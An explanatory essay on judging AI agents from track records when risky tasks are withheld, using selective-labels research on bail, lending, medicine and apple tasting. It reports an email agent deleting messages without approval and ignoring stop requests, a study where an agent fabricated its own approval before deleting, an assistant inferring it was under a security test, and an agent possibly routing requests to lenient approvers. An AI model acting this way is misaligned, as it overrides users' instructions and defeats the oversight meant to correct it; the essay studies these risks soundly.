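# Earning trust for AI agents when risky tasks are withheld from them

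## Why a safe record says little about risky tasks

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, running code or driving a car. People who put an agent to work usually start by letting it do only tasks where a mistake would do little harm. They keep the dangerous tasks for themselves and widen the agent's permissions as good results come in. The agent's track record is the observed outcomes of the tasks it has had permission to do. A task outside its permissions is a withheld task, and nobody observes how it would have gone. So the people who decide whether to trust the agent with risky work have only a record of other work. Courts and lenders had this problem before AI, because they can't observe how defendants kept in jail would have behaved if released, or whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid.

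Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had been testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and manage a user's email. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, she used a small "toy" email list, with prompts such as "Check with me" as the guardrail. The trial went well for weeks. In February 2026, Yue asked the agent to go through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots in Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* show the agent announcing a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, then continuing despite three messages telling it to stop. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

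The accounts differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox. In its message afterwards, the agent referred to hundreds of emails, some trashed and some archived. The screenshots fit the smaller figure better, since the plan shown in them excluded recent mail and the keep list.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes posts in which Yue explains that the real inbox was too big. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software replaces the earlier text with a much shorter summary. This step, called compaction, lost the instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that Yue had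 given the instruction only in the chat. OpenClaw also keeps a memory file, whose contents survive compaction. The weeks of good behaviour were real evidence, but only about inboxes small enough that the window presumably never filled.

Yue called this a rookie mistake, but most users extend trust based on an agent's record. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual, according to Digital Watch's article on the same study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, but an interruption helps only if it takes effect in time.

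### When mistakes can be put right in time

Starting on a toy inbox was sensible because mistakes there did little harm. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the inputs change and the system starts to do badly, its operators can see the bad results and train on them before anything irreversible happens, so they don't need to foresee the tricky cases.

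Christiano's goal, stated formally, is that the total loss, compared with a system that acts as its operators would want throughout, should grow no faster than ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that any single decision can change the value of the outcome, k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one, and T is the total number of decisions. The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. If ρ and k are both 1, and we ignore constants, the total loss after 10,000 decisions is about 100, or 0.01 per decision. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this type for learning problems with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Neural networks do not have a convex loss, and Christiano argues only that something similar is reasonable to expect for them.

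An agent can satisfy the bound and still cause a disaster if ρk, roughly the harm a system can do before anyone corrects it, is comparable to everything at stake. A setting is high-stakes when a single decision can do serious or irreversible harm. Yue's move from one inbox to the other made both factors worse, because the messages now mattered and correcting the agent took as long as reaching the computer. Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through many small steps if people cannot understand their combined effect.

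### What the record leaves open

Statisticians call data like an agent's track record "selective labels", meaning that an outcome (the "label") appears only if an earlier decision allowed the case to go ahead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the term with bail. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether that person would have turned up.

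D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains from experience with a small-loans company that the gap is one-sided. When loan officers had approved a loan that an algorithm would have rejected, the repayment data showed who was right. But there was no repayment data to check when the officers had rejected a loan the algorithm would have approved. An agent's track record can therefore support a decision to take permissions away, but it is a much poorer guide to granting new ones.

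An agent's record on the tasks it is allowed to do can be a poor guide to its failure rate over all tasks. In a stream of 1,000 tasks, suppose the operator allows 900 and withholds the other 100. The agent fails on 0.1% of the allowed tasks, an expected 0.9 failures, and only this rate appears in the record. If the agent would fail on 5% of the withheld tasks, that would add 5 expected failures and bring the overall rate to 0.59%, nearly six times the recorded rate. With no assumption about the withheld tasks, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.09%, if the agent would fail on none of them, to 10.09%, if it would fail on all of them.

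The width of that range is ten percentage points, exactly the share of tasks that the operator withholds. D’Amour gives a more general result of the same form, from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on comparing an untried AI system with human decision-makers. There the width of the range is proportional to the share of cases that the people refused and the AI system would accept. The number of allowed cases does not come into it. An operator could watch the agent do 900,000 safe tasks instead of 900 and would learn the 0.1% very exactly, but as long as a tenth of the work stays off limits the range remains ten points wide. (Adding easy tasks until the risky ones are only a hundredth of the total would narrow the range for the average. The failure rate on the risky tasks themselves would still be anything from 0% to 100%.)

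The same gap distorts comparisons between a new agent and a baseline, which is the person, rule or older system people already trust to do the task. Suppose a human assistant handles the 100 withheld tasks and fails on 2% of them. The assistant looks twenty times worse than the agent, which failed on 0.1% of the tasks it was given. But if the agent would fail on 5% of the withheld tasks, the assistant is the better choice for them. A fair comparison would measure both on the same tasks.

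### How much a clean run can prove

Often an agent has no failures on record. The rule of three then puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of independent tasks it has completed. If each task fails with probability p, the chance of n tasks in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A clean run of 900 tasks puts the bound at about 0.33%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without failure.

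The rule assumes that the tasks are independent and that the next task is of the same kind as the last n. An experiment modelled on Yue's inbox shows how much the rule depends on both assumptions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a mailbox of 460 messages, too many for its context window, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, with a scripted user who said only things like "Keep going", it deleted mail without approval in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email.

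A record of 100 sessions without a failure would put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate if the sessions were independent. These sessions branched from only 20 separate runs up to the point of compaction, so n is 20 and the bound is about 14%. The failure rate after compaction was 30%, well above both bounds, because they apply only to an agent that still has its instructions in view.

Some evidence from the withheld tasks would narrow the range. The technical condition, called overlap, is that every kind of case one wants to judge must sometimes go ahead, so that some outcomes exist for it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that selective labels generally allow only a range of answers. To get a single figure, the analysis assumes strict overlap, meaning that the chance of going ahead never falls to zero or close to it for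 any kind of case. It also assumes that, among cases that look alike in the records, the decision to allow one was unrelated to how it would turn out. A flat ban on risky tasks violates the overlap condition, and reweighting the safe tasks cannot fix that.

If the operator in the 1,000-task example picks 10 of the 100 withheld tasks at random, lets the agent do them, and all 10 go well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for withheld tasks falls from 100% to 26%. (This uses the exact formula, because 3/n is rough for so few tasks.) The top of the range for the overall failure rate falls from 10.09% to about 2.7%. No number of successes on safe tasks could have lowered either figure this far. But if the true failure rate on withheld tasks is 5%, the chance of at least one failure among the ten is 40%. That risk is acceptable where a failure means a lost newsletter, but out of the question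 where it means a death.

### Four reasons a good record misleads

A record can be misleading even if every entry is correct. Someone may have selected the cases, the new tasks may differ from the old ones, the agent may behave differently when more is at stake, or someone may have changed the agent since. It is useful to distinguish these problems because they have different remedies.

Withholding tasks selectively makes an agent's record a poor guide to the withheld tasks, even if the agent and the work stay the same. Operators hold back tasks that look difficult, often because of signs that nobody records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* raises this problem about judges, who may see things in court that never reach the data. Matching withheld tasks to allowed ones that look similar on paper then fails, because the unrecorded signs are what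 set them apart. Letting some withheld tasks through at random addresses the problem directly. Where that is unacceptable, people rely on judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns patients in neurological care, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone ever observes a recovery. In the study, experts estimate what would have happened in the uncertain cases. Using their informed guesses is better than leaving those patients out, though the guesses may be wrong.

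When new tasks differ from the old ones, the problem is transfer, or how far performance on one set of tasks predicts performance on another. Even a difference in length can matter. Shyamal Anadkat, formerly an applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over 20 of them. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Wang and colleagues found that agents also lose instructions in longer sessions, which a trial on short sessions would mostly have missed. In sessions with a tool-using agent, a user's standing instruction survived compaction up to about 90% of the time when the session was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). For one of the summarising set-ups, an instruction given at the start survived 59% of the time at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000.

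In a larger example from medicine, Liu and colleagues describe how outside researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system already in wide use. They found that it had missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. The remedy for such differences is to test under real working conditions, as far as one can list them in advance.

An agent may also behave differently because more is at stake, or because it notices signs that nothing is. There is little evidence on this from ordinary use. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited strangers to trick an OpenClaw assistant by email into revealing a secret file. More than 6,000 emails failed, but at around the 500th the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". When a batch of emails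 began with obvious attacks, it also became more suspicious of the rest, and Irarrázaval had to change the set-up so that it read each email afresh. The 6,000 failed attacks are therefore weak evidence of how the assistant would handle a single clever email on a quiet day, though they don't prove it would be laxer. An agent can respond to such signs without scheming, but one that behaves well in order to win wider permissions would produce the same clean record.

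Finally, an agent may have changed since it earned its good record. Agents consist of a model, instructions, memory and other software, and changing any of these can alter their behaviour. Wang and colleagues kept the summarising model fixed and changed only the prompt telling it how to summarise. The share of instructions from real software projects that survived summarising rose from 21.4% to 28.6%, but retention on long chat histories got slightly worse. An update's effect on one kind of work therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

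Yue's agent had also changed. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every line she could find in its instruction files that told it to be proactive, though she was not sure afterwards whether she had missed one. After the incident, the agent wrote itself a permanent rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. The rule is in the memory file, so it should survive compaction, and it may well prevent a repeat. But the weeks on the toy inbox are now a record of an earlier version, so the count of clean runs used in the rule of three goes back to zero unless someone can give a good reason why the change did not affect the old behaviour.

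## Bail decisions in New York: judging an algorithm on cases it never decided

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, such as missing a court date or committing another crime. Algorithms can also make such predictions from court records. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) explained in *The Selective Labels Problem* why it is hard to tell whether the algorithms' predictions are better than the judges'. The records show how defendants behaved on release only if a judge released them, and judges also see things in the courtroom that aren't recorded in the algorithm's data.

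Either difficulty would be manageable alone. If every defendant were released, an analyst could see everyone's outcome, and it wouldn't matter what the judge had noticed. If the files held everything the judge knew, the analyst could estimate each jailed defendant's outcome from released defendants with the same file, as long as there were some. With both difficulties present, those estimates are unreliable, because the judge may have jailed one defendant and released another with the same file for reasons the file doesn't show.

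Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 who have relatives in the courtroom, and 6 of them later miss a court date. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 20 would have missed a court date if released. An algorithm trained only on the released defendants would estimate a 10% failure rate for people with this file. A city that relied on that estimate and released all 100 would expect 10 missed court dates and get 26.

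Testing the algorithm on a fresh batch of released defendants, however large, would not expose the mistake, because 10% of them fail too.

### What stricter judges could have done

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made part of the comparison without guessing any outcomes. Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, with each person's prior record and current charge, the judge's decision and, for those released, what happened next. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so "crime" in the New York figures means a missed court date unless stated otherwise.

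The prediction model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees of yes-or-no questions and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers tested it on defendants they had kept out of the training data. The model predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% of defendants would miss court if released. Judges released 48.5% of this group. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, only slightly below the predicted rate, so the judges do not appear to have released only the safe ones. Among the same released defendants, 62.7% committed other new crimes, and 4.8% committed murder, rape or robbery.

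These figures don't prove that the judges misjudged anyone. A judge may know that a defendant is risky and still think jail too harsh. In a follow-up study of New York judges, the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) lists this as one of two basic obstacles, alongside the judges' private information. Nobody has a record of a judge's preferences, which may include more leniency towards young defendants or people with unusual family circumstances.

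Kleinberg and colleagues got around the obstacle by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Each case goes to whichever judge is working in the courtroom that day. Among cases from the same borough, courthouse, year and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics showed no relation to the judge's leniency, so strict and lenient judges decided about similar defendants. If the judges agreed about who was risky and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the additional people strict judges detained would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release.

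The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group detained more defendants than the most lenient group did. All of these additional detentions could have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% did.

Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and cut crime by 18.7%. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate that jailing defendants in order of predicted risk, highest first, would have achieved the same cut with an increase of 6.3 points. With the full 13.0-point increase, it would have cut crime by 32.9%. Both calculations start with the defendants whom lenient judges released and select some of them to jail. Records show what these defendants did after release, so the crimes that jailing them would have prevented can be counted without guessing.

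The paper's best-known figure, a 24.7% fall in crime, has weaker support. It comes from a simulation in which the algorithm ranked all defendants and the overall jailing rate stayed the same. With crime held constant instead, about 42% fewer people would be in jail. But the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and there is no record of what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar files, which is the step that went wrong in the example of the 100 identical files.

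The researchers had reasons to think the error was small in New York. Their results stayed qualitatively similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what the files left out. They also trained a second model to imitate the judges by predicting, from the file alone, whether a judge would release someone. If the unrecorded facts had helped the judges, the judges should have outperformed this model. Instead, the model did much better, which suggests that the judges' departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise. This is good evidence about judges on average, but it doesn't rule out that a judge sometimes noticed something important about a particular defendant.

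Other goals could also explain some of the judges' choices, but the simulated policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and an appropriately designed version also reduced racial disparities in jail. A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan used a different method and reached a more limited conclusion. He estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

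### Contraction, with numbers

Lakkaraju and colleagues turned the idea of only adding detentions into a general test called contraction. It starts with the judge who has the highest release rate. Say this judge hears 100 cases, jails 10 defendants and releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The algorithm ranks those 90 by predicted risk.

To test the algorithm at a release rate of 80%, 20 of the 100 defendants have to be in jail. The judge has already jailed 10, so the analyst takes the 10 released defendants whom the algorithm ranks riskiest and counts them as jailed too. If 6 of those 10 missed court, 12 failures are left, and the algorithm's failure rate is 12 per 100 cases. (The rate counts everyone who came before the judge, including people in jail, who can't miss court. Among the 80 released, it is 15%.)

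Detaining 10 of the 90 at random would have prevented about 2 of the 18 failures and left 16. The algorithm's ranking leaves 12, so it is better than chance. To compare it with a person, suppose a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 15 of them fail. At the same release rate, the algorithm has 3 fewer failures per 100 defendants.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges have comparable caseloads. If the lenient judge mostly handles minor charges, 12 failures per 100 may reflect the charges. The judges must also differ in leniency, because contraction can only evaluate release rates below the highest one any judge has tried. It can't evaluate a release rate of 95%, which would mean freeing some of the 10 people even the lenient judge jailed.

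Another limitation is that the 12 failures result from the combined choices of the lenient judge and the algorithm. The judge jailed the first 10 people, and the algorithm chose only the next 10. Alone, the algorithm might have chosen differently from the start. Suppose it would have jailed only 4 of the judge's 10. Its list of 20 would then include 16 people whom the judge released, and the other 6 whom the judge jailed would go free. If 8 of the 16 had missed court, 10 known failures would remain, plus anywhere from 0 to 6 among the people newly released. The algorithm's own failure rate would be between 10 and 16 per 100. This range narrows as the algorithm agrees with the judge on more of the first 10.

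If the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting the worst defendants, part of the algorithm's apparent advantage under contraction would come from their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues considered this explanation for their results and found evidence against it. Small samples are a more common problem. With 12 failures in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 6% to 20%, so the stricter judge's 15 could easily be as good. One judge's caseload is seldom large enough, so it helps to pool cases from judges of similar leniency, as the New York study did.

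### Using all the judges at once

Contraction uses outcomes only from the most lenient judge's cases. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use every judge's cases by treating the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. The method assumes that judges differ in how readily they release defendants with similar files, and that the court assigns judges without regard to anything about the defendants that the files leave out. It also assumes that a judge affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether to release the defendant, which determines whether there is an outcome to record.

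Under these conditions, each judge's record gives a range for the failure rate if everyone went free. As in the earlier 1,000-task example, the low end is the rate if none of the unobserved cases would have failed, and the high end is the rate if all of them would have. The lenient judge's record, with 18 failures and 10 people in jail, gives a range of 18% to 28%. The stricter judge's, with 15 failures and 20 in jail, gives 15% to 35%. Since both judges see the same mix of defendants, the true rate must lie in both ranges.

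So far the stricter judge adds no information. But suppose a third judge jails 15 people out of 100, and only 10 of the 85 released defendants fail. This judge's range is 10% to 25%, and only rates from 18% to 25% fit all three judges' ranges. Although the third judge jails more people than the lenient one, this judge adds information by choosing better whom to jail.

Getting a single figure instead of a range also requires assuming that, among people who look alike on paper, a defendant's risk is unrelated to how much their chance of release depends on the judge. The failure rate for everyone is then the difference in failures between two judges divided by the difference in releases. For the lenient judge and the stricter one, that is (18 − 15)/(90 − 80), or 30%.

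This answer is impossible because the lenient judge's record rules out anything above 28%. If the gap isn't due to chance, the extra assumption must be false. The ten additional people the lenient judge releases are riskier than average, as one would expect if judges have some ability to assess risk. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumption very strong and often implausible.

They tried both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They invented ten loan officers, assigned the loans to them at random and hid the outcomes of those the officers refused. Models trained with the ranges predicted repayment better than models trained with the single figures, even when the researchers had built the data so that the extra assumption was true. They attribute this to how the single figure is calculated, which involves dividing one estimated difference by another and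 is unstable in practice.

Subtracting one judge's totals from another's can also give badly wrong answers, because it assumes that the judges differ only in strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example with two judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. Out of 1,000 people, 600 were negligent and 400 were careful. The first judge finds 570 of the negligent people and 20 of the careful ones liable, while the second finds 330 of the negligent people and 180 of the careful ones liable. The first judge therefore finds 240 more negligent people liable and 160 fewer careful ones, so the two differ much more in accuracy than in strictness. In the totals, the first judge just seems slightly stricter, at 59% against 51%. An analyst using those totals might start studying the 80 people per 1,000 who are liable only because they met the first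 judge, although no such group exists. The ranges avoid this problem because they need only comparable caseloads, and differences in accuracy can even help to narrow them, as the third bail judge's record did.

If all the judges refuse bail in some kind of case, each judge's range for it runs from 0% to 100%, and so does the combined range. Randomly assigning cases to judges can't narrow that range.

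### When every expert says no

Judges often agree unanimously to refuse release, because some cases look easy. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) mention that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. If no judge can release them, their outcomes are never observed, so reweighting can't help even if the files contain everything relevant.

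De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' refusals to fill in missing outcomes. First they train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which is straightforward because every case has one. If the predicted chance of going ahead is below a threshold, such as 5%, they assume the experts are right and enter the case in the training data as if the feared outcome, or its absence, had been observed. Otherwise they train on real outcomes.

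The researchers tested this on 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the county learns whether a child later goes into care only if it investigates the call. On the real data, the method made almost no difference to overall accuracy, since staff were rarely near-unanimous about dismissing a call. It helped on a partly artificial version of the data, in which the researchers changed the staff decisions so that every call was dismissed unless it looked very likely to need investigating. There, a model trained only on investigated calls gave poor predictions for the dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated calls didn't reveal the problem.

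The method works only if the experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't show whether they do. Their later version checks that the agreement is broad by estimating how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction, so that one prolific expert's decisions aren't mistaken for a consensus. This check is useful, but it wouldn't detect a bias shared by the whole office.

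Asking experts for explicit estimates has a similar limitation. The cardiac-arrest study mentioned earlier, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, had 2,497 patients, and for 1,429 of them nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. The researchers compared a neural network trained only on known outcomes with one trained to follow the experts' estimates closely. The two networks were equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes by their chance of recovery. For the other patients, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' average estimates by a mean of 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5.

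A hospital that judged the two networks only by how well they ranked known patients would have no reason to prefer either, although they disagree sharply about most of the people in the study. Following the experts also raised the second network's average squared error for known patients from 0.116 to 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving everyone a 50% chance. The network had learned to be pessimistic about nearly everybody. We can't tell from the study whether the experts' own pessimism was justified, because the patients concerned had died or their treatment had stopped.

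### Facts from outside the record

The rate among untested cases can sometimes be estimated from a known overall rate. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram over a ten-year period, and about 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The other 49% were not tested, but national statistics put the rate for all women in the group at about 2%. The tested women account for roughly 1.5 of those 2 percentage points (51% of 3%), which leaves about 0.5 points for the untested women, or a rate of about 1%.

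Balachandar and colleagues build this total into a statistical model as what they call a prevalence constraint. In the model, both the result of a test and the decision to test depend on the patient's risk, including risk that doctors judge from signs they don't record. They also add an expertise constraint, the assumption that certain features affect who gets a test only through the risk of disease. A woman's height, for example, may be related to her risk of cancer, but a doctor has no separate reason to send tall women for mammograms. If tall women are tested more often, the model can therefore treat this as evidence that their risk is higher.

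Without the known total, the model's estimates of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts decades of medical evidence. Women who have a mammogram before the usual screening age tend to have a particular reason, so the youngest tested women were unusually high-risk. With the total included, the false trend disappeared. The researchers could also check some predictions for untested women, because some of these women came back for a later visit. Among those who returned, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. Women who return may differ from those who don't, but this is still a better check than is possible in most studies of selective labels.

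The method depends on the fact that an untested woman can still develop cancer, which will probably show up in national statistics sooner or later. But failures that jail prevents never happen, and neither do an AI agent's failures on withheld tasks, so no survey can count them. The agent's operator therefore has no known total to subtract from. The nearest substitute would be figures from another company that lets the same agent do the same tasks.

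### A model that ranks patients backwards

A selective record usually makes a model look better than it is, and in some circumstances it can also reverse the model's ranking. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blocked artery by inserting a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. They do this for only a small share of emergency patients, so only those patients have a confirmed diagnosis.

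Some dangerous heart conditions leave no trace on an ECG. When a patient's ECG looks normal, doctors order the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. So tested patients with normal ECGs often have hidden disease. A model that uses only the ECG and is trained only on tested patients may therefore predict a higher risk when the ECG is normal.

In their simulation, the researchers gave tested patients with the most normal ECGs a 75% chance of disease and those with the most abnormal ECGs a 56% chance. Among untested patients, the figures were 14% and 56%. A model could therefore learn the risks of tested patients perfectly and still rank untested patients in reverse order.

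Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. In real hospital data, three models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770 at predicting which patients who had the invasive test would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Among untested patients, their AUROCs for predicting serious heart problems or death within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478. These are below 0.5, so untested patients who had these events tended to get lower risk scores than those who didn't.

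Untested patients have no confirmed diagnosis, so the two tests used different outcomes, which may explain some of the drop. But a poorly matched outcome would normally move a score towards 0.5, not below it. Models trained on types of heart attack that more often show up on an ECG did reasonably well on the same untested patients, scoring 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310.

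Reweighting did not solve the problem. In one version of the simulation, Schubert and colleagues gave more weight to tested patients whose ECGs made a test unlikely, so that the training data would resemble the untested group. The AUROC was 0.378 with or without these weights. It rose to 0.638 when the weights also took account of the additional clinical signs that had led doctors to order the test. An analyst who doesn't have those signs can't make this correction, and is left with training on an outcome that can be detected from the model's inputs and finding a way to check the model on people outside the tested group.

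### Human approvers as judges

Many organisations let an AI agent request permission for risky actions and have staff approve or refuse each request. The log of these decisions resembles the bail records, and staff often know things about a request that aren't in the log.

Suppose several approvers share an agent's requests at random, and on average they approve 80%, but one of them approves 95%. The company wants an automatic filter to do part of this work. Using contraction, it can take the lenient approver's log, remove the requests the filter considers riskiest, and count the failures that remain at an approval rate of 90% or 80%. This can support giving the agent modestly more freedom, because the company can see how it performs at approval rates above the average. No special experiment is needed, since the lenient approver has already allowed the riskier requests. The result applies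 to the filter working behind that approver, who continues to refuse the same 5%.

In an ordinary office the conditions are easy to break. If difficult requests go to a senior person, or if staff pick the ones they understand from a queue, the caseloads are no longer comparable. An approver who corrects a request before allowing it, or watches while the agent carries it out, affects the outcome in ways unrelated to leniency. The agent could also make the assignment less random if it can see who is on duty and learns to save certain requests for the person who usually agrees. Assigning requests by lottery, hiding the approver's identity from the agent and logging every edit would deal with much of this.

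The reversal in the heart study could also happen with a filter. Staff might approve a command to delete a database only when they know the database is a disposable test copy, so that all the approved deletions go well. A filter trained on the commands, but not on what the staff knew, would learn that deleting databases is one of the safest things an agent can do. Asking approvers to record their reasons would supply some of the missing information, and would probably help more than a larger log.

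None of this helps with tasks that every approver refuses. The company could treat unanimous refusals as correct, as in the hotline study, and that may be sensible when the filter is meant to imitate cautious staff. But if the company records each refusal as a failure, the agent can never earn permission to do the task, however capable it becomes, and the record will seem to confirm that the staff were right. If no one has ever let the agent make a payment above $10,000, its failure rate on such payments will stay unknown until someone deliberately approves a few.

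## Loans: learning about applicants who would be refused

Lenders have long had to decide whether to approve a few doubtful applicants to learn whether they repay. As the small-loans company found, repayment data can reveal mistaken approvals but never mistaken refusals, so a lender trains its next scoring model on files that contain no evidence against its refusals. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racist policy that rejects everyone from one group. This policy produces no data about the group, so nothing guarantees that a later model will judge its members correctly.

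Lenders have occasionally approved every applicant for a while. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German company that granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of normally accepted loans. If about 69% of the borrowers would have passed the usual scoring, the same share as among Kreditech's other applicants, then those it would normally have refused defaulted at roughly 3.2 times the accepted rate. The scoring did identify riskier applicants, but Kreditech could not have learned how much riskier they were from the accepted loans alone.

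Estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid is a poor substitute for approving some applicants at random and observing what happens. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) checked their methods on a set of randomly approved loans. They found that filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants improved a scoring model only modestly, and that tests on previously accepted clients were misleading about which methods worked.

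### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long first formalized the problem in 1992, in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. They described a learner that must accept or reject each item in a series and gets feedback only on those it accepts. In the usual example, tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner discovers only the first kind. They published a longer treatment, *Apple tasting*, in 2000.

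They showed how to convert a learner designed for full feedback into one that works with this partial feedback. Suppose the original learner, given full feedback, would wrongly accept at most M₊ apples and wrongly discard at most M₋. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) explain in their own *Apple Tasting* that the converted learner's expected number of mistakes over T apples is at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋).

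The second term comes from tasting some apples that look bad. If the learner tastes each of them with probability p, it wastes at most pT tastings. It gets no feedback on the apples it discards, so a mistaken belief that some kind of apple is bad lasts until a random tasting exposes it, which takes about 1/p good apples on average. With M₋ such beliefs to correct, the bound on expected mistakes is pT + M₋/p. This is lowest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(TM₋). For 10,000 apples and one mistaken belief, the learner should taste 1% of the apples it would otherwise discard, and should expect up to 200 mistakes. For a million apples the bound is 2,000 mistakes, so the share falls from 2% to 0.2%.

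This bound assumes that one of the learner's candidate rules sorts the apples perfectly. Under that assumption, Raman and colleagues prove that the unavoidable number of mistakes either stays constant, grows like √T or grows like T, depending on the set of candidate rules. The learner makes only one mistake if all kinds of apple are good except one, because it can taste everything. If all are bad except one, it has to keep sampling apples that look bad, and its mistakes grow like √T. An operator who withholds a whole category of tasks from an agent because most of them look dangerous is closer to the second case.

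Random tasting isn't strictly necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives a method without randomness for the case where some rule is perfect, though its mistake bound is slightly higher.

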